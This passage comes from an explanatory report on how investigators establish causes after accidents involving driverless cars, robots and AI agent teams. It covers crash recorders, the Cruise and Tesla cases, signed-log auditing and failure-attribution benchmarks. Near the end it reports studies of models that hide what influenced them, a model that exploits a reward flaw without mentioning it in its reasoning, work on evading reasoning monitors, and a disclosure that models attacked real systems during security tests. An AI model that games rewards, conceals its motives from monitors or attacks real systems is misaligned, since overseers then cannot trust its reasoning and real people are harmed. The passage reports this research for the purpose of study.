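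They suggest letting engineers add new kinds of entry after the machine is in use, which helps with later accidents but not with the vase that has already broken. They also suggest combining the log with outside observation, such as a security camera. A camera might record the cat, but a truck on a long journey or a robot under water often has no outside observer.

### Recorders in cars, robots and AI agents

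Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Its designers had human drivers in mind, so it stores data such as speed, braking and seat belt use. In 2024 US regulators lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds before a crash to 20. In Tempe, radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a 5-second recording would have started too late to cover that moment. Even a longer recording would not have included the radar data, because such a recorder would not have stored it.

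UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars that keep their lane automatically to carry an additional recorder, mainly to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders and meant for accident investigators. Companies that run AI agents usually keep traces too, mainly to find bugs.

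| Recorder | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags around a crash | What driving software detected and planned |
| UN recorder for automated driving | When the system started and stopped driving, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, software version | Sensor data and ordinary driving decisions |
| Ethical black box | Sensor readings, commands to motors, relevant internal states | Decisions made by other machines |
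| Typical agent trace | Instructions, tool calls, results and their times | Proof of who wrote each entry and that none is missing |

The UN recorder could show that the software was driving when a car hit someone, but not why it failed to brake. An ethical black box would come closer to explaining the decision.

Agent traces can be very detailed and still be hard to use in a dispute. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that traces usually lack the messages that led to each action, the action's intended effect, and the exact model and random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). Engineers who trust their own logs can often manage without signatures, but a supplier facing a large claim has reason to question every entry.

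Traces also tend to stop at a company's boundary. An opinion piece in Observer describes a hypothetical case in which agents from different companies diagnose a patient, write a prescription and dispense the medicine, and the patient receives the wrong drug. Each company logged what its own agent did, but none recorded what one agent passed to the next. A shared standard for recording these handoffs would solve this, but the companies have little incentive to create one, since it would show which of them was at fault.

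### Running it again

A sufficiently detailed trace lets investigators replay a recorded episode, often with one decision changed to see whether the outcome changes. This is in effect the but-for test run as an experiment. In an exact replay, investigators first reproduce the original run in every detail, so if they then change one decision, any difference in the result must come from that change.

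Saving the inputs and the random seed may be enough to replay a run of a conventional program. Large neural networks are harder to replay because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order when it handles several requests together than when it handles one. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one a language model chooses, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

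Du and Chen get exact replays by fixing the model, software versions, settings and seeds, and by running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. A customer who rents a model over the internet can do little of this, because the provider controls the servers and may update the model. The best available substitute is to run the original and the changed version many times and compare how often each ends in harm. Du and Chen accept a decision as a cause only if

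q₀ − q₁ ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here q₀ is the share of unchanged runs that end in harm and q₁ the share of changed runs. Investigators run each version n times. They choose δ, the smallest reduction they care about, and α, the chance they will accept of wrongly reporting a decision whose effect is smaller than that. If δ is 10 percentage points and α is 5 percent, the observed reduction has to be at least this large:

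| Replays of each version | Required reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 13 |

A decision's effect is especially hard to confirm when accidents are rare. If only one unchanged run in 20 ends in harm, changing a decision can lower the rate of harm by at most 5 percentage points. Even with δ set close to zero, investigators would need about 3,500 runs of each version to confirm the effect of a decision that accounts for all of the harm.

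The provider may also have replaced the model since the accident, so Du and Chen report how closely the actions in the replays match the recorded ones. If few match, the replays are evidence about a different system. When the harm is physical, someone has to simulate the world as well, so the answer also depends on the simulator.

### Cruise's partial account

A complete record is of little use to investigators who see only part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

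Cruise's staff had video of the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that the staff had intended to play the video without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept regulators from seeing all of it in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

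Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The car had recorded what happened, but regulators at first depended on the company to tell them.

### The missing Tesla snapshot

In another case, Tesla said for years that it did not have the record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Claims Journal (2026) reported that he bent to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

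According to Electrek (2025), the car automatically put together a "collision snapshot" containing video, data from its internal network and crash-recorder data, and uploaded it to Tesla within about three minutes. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car followed its normal procedure and marked its own copy for deletion.

When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, their lawyers asked for the data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found some video and log data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

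The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. In October 2024 an expert working for the plaintiffs, a hacker known online as greentheonly, examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

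The two sides disagree about why the data went missing. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding it and trying to destroy it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025 the district court found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. It ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

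The recovered snapshot showed that the car had identified a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The car's planned path went straight through where the couple stood. Both sides used this evidence at the trial. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. Both claims could be true, and the data could not establish what duty Tesla had to a driver who wasn't looking.

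In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. It argued that its conduct after the crash could not show whether the car had been defective. That is right about causation, although a jury may reasonably trust a company less if it failed to produce the main evidence. The judge denied the request in a decision published in February 2026. In November Tesla was still asking an appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

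For five and a half years, the plaintiffs could not find out what the car had detected. They found out only because the police had kept the computers and someone knew how to read a deleted file. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Signed and sealed messages

Du and Chen designed Audita for groups of machines whose makers, operators and insurers may blame one another. They intended its record to be trustworthy even if those parties are dishonest.

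Every message between machines, or between machines and their human supervisors, has five parts: the author, the content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, its intended effect, and the author's digital signature. The recipient signs a receipt. The system rejects any command that doesn't cite an earlier message, so that investigators can follow the citations back from an accident.

At regular intervals, a recorder computes a digital fingerprint of each new message, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints the results, and continues until only one is left. A change to any message would change this last fingerprint. The recorder signs it, links it to the previous batch and publishes it, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can all keep copies. Nobody can then alter or delete a message without creating a mismatch with the published fingerprint.

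After an accident, Audita sorts messages into those that pass every check, those that fail one, and those that are missing but referred to by a seal, a receipt or another message. It bases its findings on the messages that pass. Missing messages make the findings less precise. If two commands were each sufficient to cause an injury and someone has deleted one, Audita gives the remaining command a degree of responsibility between 1/2 and 1, because it can't rule out that this command acted alone.

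A similar arrangement would have shown early in the Florida case that the snapshot existed and that Tesla had received it, but it would not have given the plaintiffs its contents. Seals also can't protect a message before the recorder has sealed it, so a dishonest recorder could still drop the most recent messages.

### From messages to a verdict

Investigators first define the harm as a condition a computer can check, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations back from that moment and collects the messages that led to it. It also lists any required action that a party failed to take, such as a halt the supervisor should have sent. It counts an omission only where there was a duty to act, so it ignores the forty other machines that could have halted the warehouse platform.

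Audita then checks whether each command had its intended effect, and whether that effect contributed to the harm. If someone had locked robot B's controls before its command could move the platform, Audita would discard that command at this stage. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl test to the remaining commands and calculates degrees of responsibility. In the double command, for example, each robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Finally, it replays the episode without each supposed cause in turn, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

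The result for each party has four parts: its duty, whether it breached that duty, how far it caused the harm, and how serious the harm was. When the supervisor fails to halt the platform and the worker gets hurt, the verdict looks like this:

| Party | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor program | Send a halt when the sensor reports a person | Yes | 1 |
| Robot A | Send only permitted commands | No | 1 |

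Both caused the injury, but Audita finds only the supervisor culpable, because culpability requires a breach of duty as well as a causal contribution. If B had sent a forbidden command that never took effect, it would have breached its duty without causing the injury. A system that can only name one culprit can't represent either result.

Separating breach from causation also protects machines from a kind of framing that signatures cannot prevent. Suppose a dishonest robot sends a harmful command only if it receives an innocent robot's routine message. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the innocent robot is a cause. But it broke no rule, so Audita does not find it culpable.

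The late command is a harder case than those Du and Chen simulated, where a halt or a lock physically prevented one command from having any effect. A replay without A's command would still end in injury unless investigators also keep the platform's response to B as it was in the actual event. It is disputed whether they may do that.

### The tests

In one set of tests, language models acting as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a checker worked together on arithmetic word problems. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured how far the degrees of responsibility each method assigned were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect score.

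| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model acting as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator did not carry out a duty that would have prevented the failure. A judge that names only the solver misses the aggregator's share of the responsibility.

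The other set of tests, CulpaBench, consists of simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Du and Chen based most of the accident types on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita recovered the correct degrees of responsibility in every type tested. Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Audita assigned no blame, but the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. In another test, a robot injured a worker during maintenance because a required halt never came. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless the list of suspects included the party that had failed to act.

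Du and Chen also attacked the records by forging messages. The forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy but had no effect on the signed version. Signed messages need little storage, at about 400 bytes each, but the time needed to search for causes roughly doubles with each additional suspect event. The search took about a second with 8 events and a minute with 14.

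Surprisingly, none of the 42 real accident records resembles the double command. Where several things went wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Du and Chen include the double command because lawyers and philosophers treat it as a hard case, but investigators of factory accidents may rarely encounter it.

### Honest mistakes

Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still be wrong. The version with the answers counted such a mistake as a breach, while the other checked only whether the solver had followed its rules, which was also how the true result was defined.

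Du and Chen prove that this conflict is unavoidable for any auditor, human or machine, who has only the record. They consider two properties that people might want from a test for breach:

- It never accuses anyone who followed their duties.
- It catches everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

Suppose a party can follow all its duties and still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. Then no test has both properties, because one requires the auditor to clear that party and the other requires the auditor to accuse it.

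The theorem also shows that an auditor who catches every harmful wrong answer, and never accuses anyone who answered correctly and followed the rules, must be able to check answers to the original problems. Someone could take any problem and any proposed answer, write a record in which a rule-following solver reaches that answer, and run the auditor's test on it. An accusation would mean that the answer was wrong. Checking these answers may be as hard as the work being audited.

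Courts take a similar view of negligence, since a careful person can cause harm without being negligent. Engineers still need to find honest mistakes. If a perception program passes all its checks but mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle, Audita can show that this classification contributed to a crash. But somebody has to know there was a pedestrian and decide whether the checks were good enough.

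### Who writes the duties?

The results depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts and causes the same and changed only the standard for judging breach, culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. The dispute over the Tesla crash was partly about duties, since the two sides agreed on much of what the car had detected but not on what it should have done. A company that writes the duties for its own machines can therefore influence who is blamed long before an accident.

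Duties also account for most of Audita's advantage on the arithmetic problems. Without them, it did no better than changing one message at a time, and worse than Shapley shares. The true degrees of responsibility came from the same theory that Audita uses, which combines the Halpern–Pearl test, the Chockler–Halpern degree and a list of duties. Du and Chen calculated the true results for the simulated accidents with separate code, so Audita's scores on them are good evidence that it applies the theory correctly. But someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the scores. A more independent test would compare Audita's verdicts with those of experienced investigators on real accidents.

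No such test exists yet, and no one has tried Audita on physical robots. The comparison with judges is also somewhat dated, because the main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. Current models might be less likely to name a culprit.

Audita is also limited to tracing influence that passes through its messages. If one robot blocks another's camera, or a manager gives an instruction by phone, the record may contain nothing about it. Du and Chen tested this by moving 31 percent of the coordination between simulated robots outside the record. Audita then missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale) but did not shift it onto anyone else.

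The same limit applies to decisions people made before the system started running. Audita might have shown that Uber's braking delay contributed to Herzberg's death, but it could not have identified who approved the delay unless Uber had also put that approval in the record.

Most existing logs lack the signatures and exact replays that Audita relies on. When Du and Chen tested a reduced version on 184 ordinary agent logs that could not be replayed, it identified the right agent in 41 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for the language-model judges.

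## How reliably can the decisive error be found?

Even with a complete trace, someone still has to find the decisive error. In vehicle software, engineers know how the parts connect and can often say what each part should have reported. Automated searches now find most faults in tests. Errors are harder to locate in groups of language-model agents. The best models find the decisive step about half the time in short logs and less often in long ones, and experts reading the same log often disagree about where it is.

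### Faults in combined perception

Driverless cars usually combine sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar so that one can compensate for another's errors, but this also makes faults hard to locate. One version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, passes its data through ten software modules in three branches. One branch runs a neural network on lidar data, another groups nearby lidar points into clusters, and the third looks for objects in camera images. Later modules merge the results, estimate shapes and track each object. If a pedestrian is missing from the final list, every branch may have failed to detect her, or one may have detected her and a later module discarded the detection. A module that works correctly may also give a wrong output because its input was wrong.

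In *ACAV* (2024), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues worked on automating the analysis of accident recordings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025) that such methods work poorly when modules depend on one another in complicated ways. Their method replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one, reruns the scene and checks whether the failure disappears. This applies the but-for test to software modules. A simulator can supply the correct output because it has the exact position of every object.

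The search saves time by starting where branches meet. It corrects the branch with the fewest modules and checks the merged result. If that is now right, the search keeps the corrected branch and drops the others; otherwise, it drops the corrected branch. It then corrects the first half of the modules in the remaining chain together. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault. The search then checks the first half separately by its own output, so that a later fault cannot mask an earlier one.

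The method had an F1 score of 95.4 percent on seven groups of real faults that Autoware's developers had reported, while three earlier methods scored between 47 and 75 percent. F1 combines the share of modules named by the method that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that it named. The search took about three reruns and less than five minutes per failure. When the researchers injected several faults at once, the method scored 88.6 percent.

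These scores give full credit for finding any one complete path to the failure, and there may be several. In a road test, Autoware missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead, and the search found two such paths. One ran through the lidar network and a module that validates its detections, and correcting both made the cone appear. When the method has to name the modules on every path, its score for the camera and lidar system drops from 97.5 to 78.3 percent. The lower score matters for redundancy because an engineer who repairs only one path lets the car detect the cone but leaves it dependent on that path.

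Sometimes the search leads close to a human decision. Autoware missed one truck partly because its developers had set the maximum size for trucks too low. In another case, the car treated an uphill ramp as an obstacle and got stuck. The search ruled out object recognition, and further analysis showed that the planning software was also reading unfiltered lidar data.

The tests did not include radar, and all seven groups of real faults involved missed obstacles. After a real crash, someone also has to reconstruct what each module should have reported. More fundamentally, the method ignores failures that occur only when several faults combine. Wang and colleagues found none in Autoware, but in the factory accidents that Du and Chen collected, when several things went wrong, each was necessary for the accident. In such a case, correcting the first half of the chain would prevent the failure,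 and the search would wrongly rule out the second half as a cause.

### Which obstacles caused the crash?

Investigators may be unable to examine or correct a car's individual modules, for instance because one neural network does all the steering. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, therefore look for the cause in the car's surroundings. They use a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. Their explanation of a crash is a set of obstacles that produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track, but not if some of them are removed.

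The set may include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected, since the car could not have reacted to the others. The crash must also be of the same type, which here means the car hits the same obstacle. If removing an obstacle makes the car hit a different one, the remaining obstacles explain a new crash.

Trying every combination of detected obstacles soon takes too long. A faster search begins by removing random groups of obstacles and noting when the crash disappears. It estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group that contains it. It then puts obstacles back on an empty track, most responsible first, until the crash happens again. An optional last step trims the result by trying every combination within it. For tracks with 15 obstacles, the median results were:

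| Search | Simulated runs | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,152 | 3 |
| Guided, with trimming (200 random trials) | 399 | 3 |
| Guided, without trimming (100 random trials) | 109 | 9.5 |

The guided search does not always save work. With only 100 random trials, the trimmed version needed 1,261 runs, more than trying everything. On tracks with six obstacles, trying everything took 64 runs, fewer than any guided search. The evidence comes from 32 crashes, eight at each of four levels of difficulty.

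King's College London's announcement, *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash*, advertises savings of "orders of magnitude", but the measured saving on the hardest tracks was about threefold for an exact explanation and tenfold for a rough one. The title is also too strong, because the method identifies obstacles that were enough to cause the crash, but not the software fault that made the car mishandle them. Engineers can still use the result to build new test scenes.

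Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, which lets investigators move obstacles as well as remove them and takes into account how large a change would have avoided the crash. They point out that one crash can have several minimal explanations. Two investigators could therefore name different obstacles and both be right.

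### The earliest decisive step

Language-model agents mostly exchange free text, and there is seldom a simulator that can determine what each message should have contained. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, add that an error's origin becomes harder to see as the error spreads between agents. Failure attribution is the search for that origin, meaning the agent and the step from which a failed run went wrong.

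*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a separate group from the Autoware researchers) formally states the usual definition, in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have saved a failed run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. The decisive error is the step with the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

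Suppose a user asks four agents for a café within a five-minute walk:

1. The planner passes on the request, including the limit.
2. The searcher ignores the limit and picks a café 20 minutes away.
3. The writer puts that café in the answer.
4. The checker approves the answer.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have made the run succeed. Step 4 counts because a careful checker would have sent the answer back. Under the definition, step 2 is the decisive error because it came first.

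Like the but-for test, the definition sometimes identifies no cause. If there is no checker and a second searcher also gets the opening hours wrong, correcting only one of the searches still leaves the answer wrong.

### From 14 percent to about half

The best-known test of failure attribution is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs on general research and assistant tasks. Of these, 126 come from agent teams assembled by a program and average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 29 steps. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

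In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best scores were 53.5 percent for naming the right agent and 14.2 percent for naming the right step. Wang and colleagues report that random guessing finds the right step in about 19 percent of the short runs and 4 percent of the long ones.

Methods built for the task soon did better. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GraphTracer, a model from 2025 trained to attribute failures, found the right step in 50 percent of the short runs and 29 percent of the long ones. The best general-purpose models now do at least as well without such training. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported results for twelve models, including these four:

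| Model | Right agent, short (%) | Right step, short (%) | Right agent, long (%) | Right step, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |
| Qwen 7B (a small open model) | 30 | 13 | 46 | 0 |

The test sets were small. Judging from the percentages, there were about 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so 39 percent means 11 traces out of 28. By a standard calculation, that is compatible with a true success rate between about 24 and 58 percent. Among the long traces, one Opus model found the step in only one more trace than the other.

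The agent scores are also less informative than they look. A model that picks the wrong step still gets credit for the agent if the same agent acted at both that step and the decisive one. An agent may act many times in a long run, so an engineer who knows only which agent erred may still have many steps to read.

### What small models encode

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail because they lack the information they need or because they don't use it in their answers. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, at the end of each step in a trace. They then trained a probe, here a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish the decisive step from the others, and took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

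When asked in the best of three ways, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 14 percent of the short traces, while the probe on the same model identified it in 48 percent. On the long traces, the figures were 7 and 29 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode much more about the failure than their answers show.

The probe was trained on labelled traces and the model was not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what mistakes in this benchmark tend to look like. Another experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers found a few attention heads, components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on, that tended to focus on the decisive step. When they fed the step these heads picked out into the components that produce the answer, the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers rose from 14 to 30 percent on short traces, but only from 7 to 11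 percent on long ones. The researchers used labels to choose the heads, but this leaves less room for learning patterns specific to the benchmark than training a probe does.

None of the probes found the decisive step as often as the best large models did when asked directly. Probes may still help a company that wants to analyse private logs with a small model on its own computers. The probes locate a mistake in another system's log, which is a different task from explaining why a model made its own decision.

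### Following the data

A plain prompt gives the model the log as one long text, even though a step may depend on something that happened twenty steps earlier. Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, first turns the log into a graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks and lists each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results. It then links each step to the earlier outputs that step used.

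Next, the model describes what success on each subtask would have looked like. It works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks that fell short and then for the agents and steps responsible. To separate the origin of an error from its effects, it follows the data back to the step where valid inputs first produced a wrong result. It also discards mistakes that the agents later corrected. In the café example, the checker's approval leads back to the writer's answer and then to the search, which received the correct limit but returned a café outside it.

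| Method | Right step, short (%) | Right step, long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Graph alone | 24.6 | 19.0 |
| Full CHIEF method | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| Repeated replays (FAMAS) | 23.8 | 41.4 |

The graph alone accounts for only part of the gain. On long runs it reduced the share of correctly named agents from 50 to 38 percent, perhaps because it gave the model too much to consider. The full method raised that share to 78 percent. A wrong link in the graph can cause errors in every later step, and the method assumes that each failure has a single root cause.

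FAMAS, an earlier method that runs the task repeatedly and compares the results statistically, was better than CHIEF at finding the decisive step in long runs, but it processed about eight times as much text. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on only about half the benchmark, using ordinary prompts and no graph. The best of these models matched CHIEF on short traces and scored higher on long ones. CHIEF's results came from an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the method might also improve the results of newer ones.

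### More than one right answer

All these scores assume that each run has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by giving 289 logs to three experts, who worked independently and could mark any number of steps as causing the failure. All three experts agreed on only 16.2 percent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two experts marked another 27.8 percent, and only one expert marked the other 56.1 percent.

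Some of the disagreement was about how the agents should have approached the task. One analyst might expect them to search the web first and count starting with code as a mistake, while another might accept either order.

The figures count steps, so they don't show that experts disagreed about most failures. Three experts could agree on the main mistake in a run and each add a different minor one. The experts could also mark every harmful step, not just the earliest decisive one. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts name one agent and one step per failure, and agreement was fairly good. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before discussing the uncertain cases.

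In and colleagues argue that language models looked bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They instead scored models on how well they ranked the steps, giving the most credit when the steps that every expert had marked came first. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.82 and 0.50.

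This only partly supports their argument. A score of 0.44 still leaves much room for improvement. Newer models have also made large gains on Who&When, which still accepts only one answer, so earlier models' weakness must have been part of the problem.

### Missing inputs and missed checks

The logs may also be inadequate. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When cases, developers can't reliably identify the cause from such a log. In the café example, a log without inputs would not show whether the five-minute limit reached the searcher. If it didn't, the searcher's choice may have been reasonable, and the mistake happened earlier.

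They built a benchmark of 220 failures, TraceElephant, with full records and software for running each task again. An agent that searched these records got the following results:

| Available evidence | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Full record | 66 | 30 |
| Full record and replay | 67 | 33 |

The full record helped far more than replay did. These figures assume that the investigating agent knows the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 26 percent for identifying the decisive step. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can reliably recover an unrecorded instruction.

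Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, although most of its failures began with one. The search identified 52 percent of the decisive steps that came late in a run, but only 8 percent of the early ones. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a failed web search is obvious immediately.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the first point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching mistakes, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses its chance. In the café example, the decisive step is the checker's approval at step 4, whereas under the usual definition it is the search at step 2. A method could analyse the run correctly and still be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

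### Choosing a repair or a defendant

For an engineer, a wrong attribution need not do much harm, because a rerun can expose it. If a model finds the right step in 39 percent of long traces, a team that always repairs the step the model picks will miss the labelled mistake about three times in five, and may change something that was working. The team should therefore get several candidate steps, preferably from different models, and try correcting each one in a replay before changing the system.

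Several defensible answers can even be useful to an engineer. If either a better search or a more careful check would have prevented the failure, the team can make the easier repair first, or make both so that one agent catches the other's future mistakes.

A court has to decide who pays, and it can't test its choice by running the accident again. In civil cases, a claim usually has to be more likely true than not. Naming the right agent in 82 percent of long traces doesn't show that a finding about a real accident meets this standard, because the figure is an average over about 28 traces that experts had already blamed on an agent. A real accident may have no culprit, and the language-model judges in Du and Chen's tests named one in every accident that nobody had caused. A benchmark that contains only failures with a labelled culprit can't measure how often a judge makes this mistake.

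The choice of definition could also decide the case. If one company supplied the searcher and another the checker, the usual definition points to the first company and TraceElephant's to the second. A more accurate model would not settle this, because the court has to decide what each company's agent was required to do. Identifying the agent also does not establish who is responsible, since the mistake may lie in instructions its user wrote. For now, automated attribution is more useful to lawyers for deciding which records to demand than for proving fault.

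## Can investigators learn why a trained model made a decision?

A log can show that an agent ignored a user's request for a café within five minutes' walk without showing why. The agent may have overlooked the limit, misjudged the distance, or noticed that the café was too far and preferred its reviews. An engineer would repair each of these differently. In ordinary software, engineers can read the rule that produced a choice, as investigators did with Uber's braking delay. A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person chose, so investigators have to rely on less direct evidence:

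| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | What the model put into words before it acted | It may leave out or misstate what swayed the model |
| Repeated runs with one circumstance changed | Whether that circumstance made a difference | It tests only explanations that somebody thought of |
| Measurements of internal computation | Which internal steps led to an output | They cover only part of the computation |

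### What models leave out

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it shows what actually led to the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably swayed it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

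They also trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks, the exploit appeared in its reasoning in less than 2 percent of cases. An investigator therefore learns little from finding no trace of a motive in a model's reasoning.

Those models date from early 2025, and they could use the hints without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to work out what to do. A task that takes an agent many hours is closer to that case, but the agent can still write down every step of a plan without explaining why it chose that plan.

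Written reasoning can also mislead by what it includes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during security tests. It explained that the models seemed to have believed the targets were simulated. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after further analysis, the company withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said it believed.

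### Changing one circumstance

Investigators can check a model's explanation of a decision by changing something the model read and replaying the situation. If the model attacked a target because it believed the target was simulated, clear evidence that the target is real should make attacks less common in the replays.

In one incident that Anthropic examined, a model stopped its attack immediately after identifying the target as real. When the company restarted the model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most runs, so the original decision to stop may have been chance. An investigator with only the log might have concluded that this model stops whenever it identifies a target as real.

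A change can also have effects the investigators don't intend. A note that a target is real may lead the model to infer that it is being watched, and a fall in attacks would then be weak evidence of how it treats real people. The model may also behave differently than it did in the original task if it detects that it is in a replay.

### Attribution graphs

Measurements of a model's internal computation could in principle show what swayed it even if it wrote nothing down. One of the most detailed methods is the attribution graph, a map of the steps that led a model to one particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how to build one:

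1. Train a substitute for part of the network. It imitates that part using "features", units that are active only on certain inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
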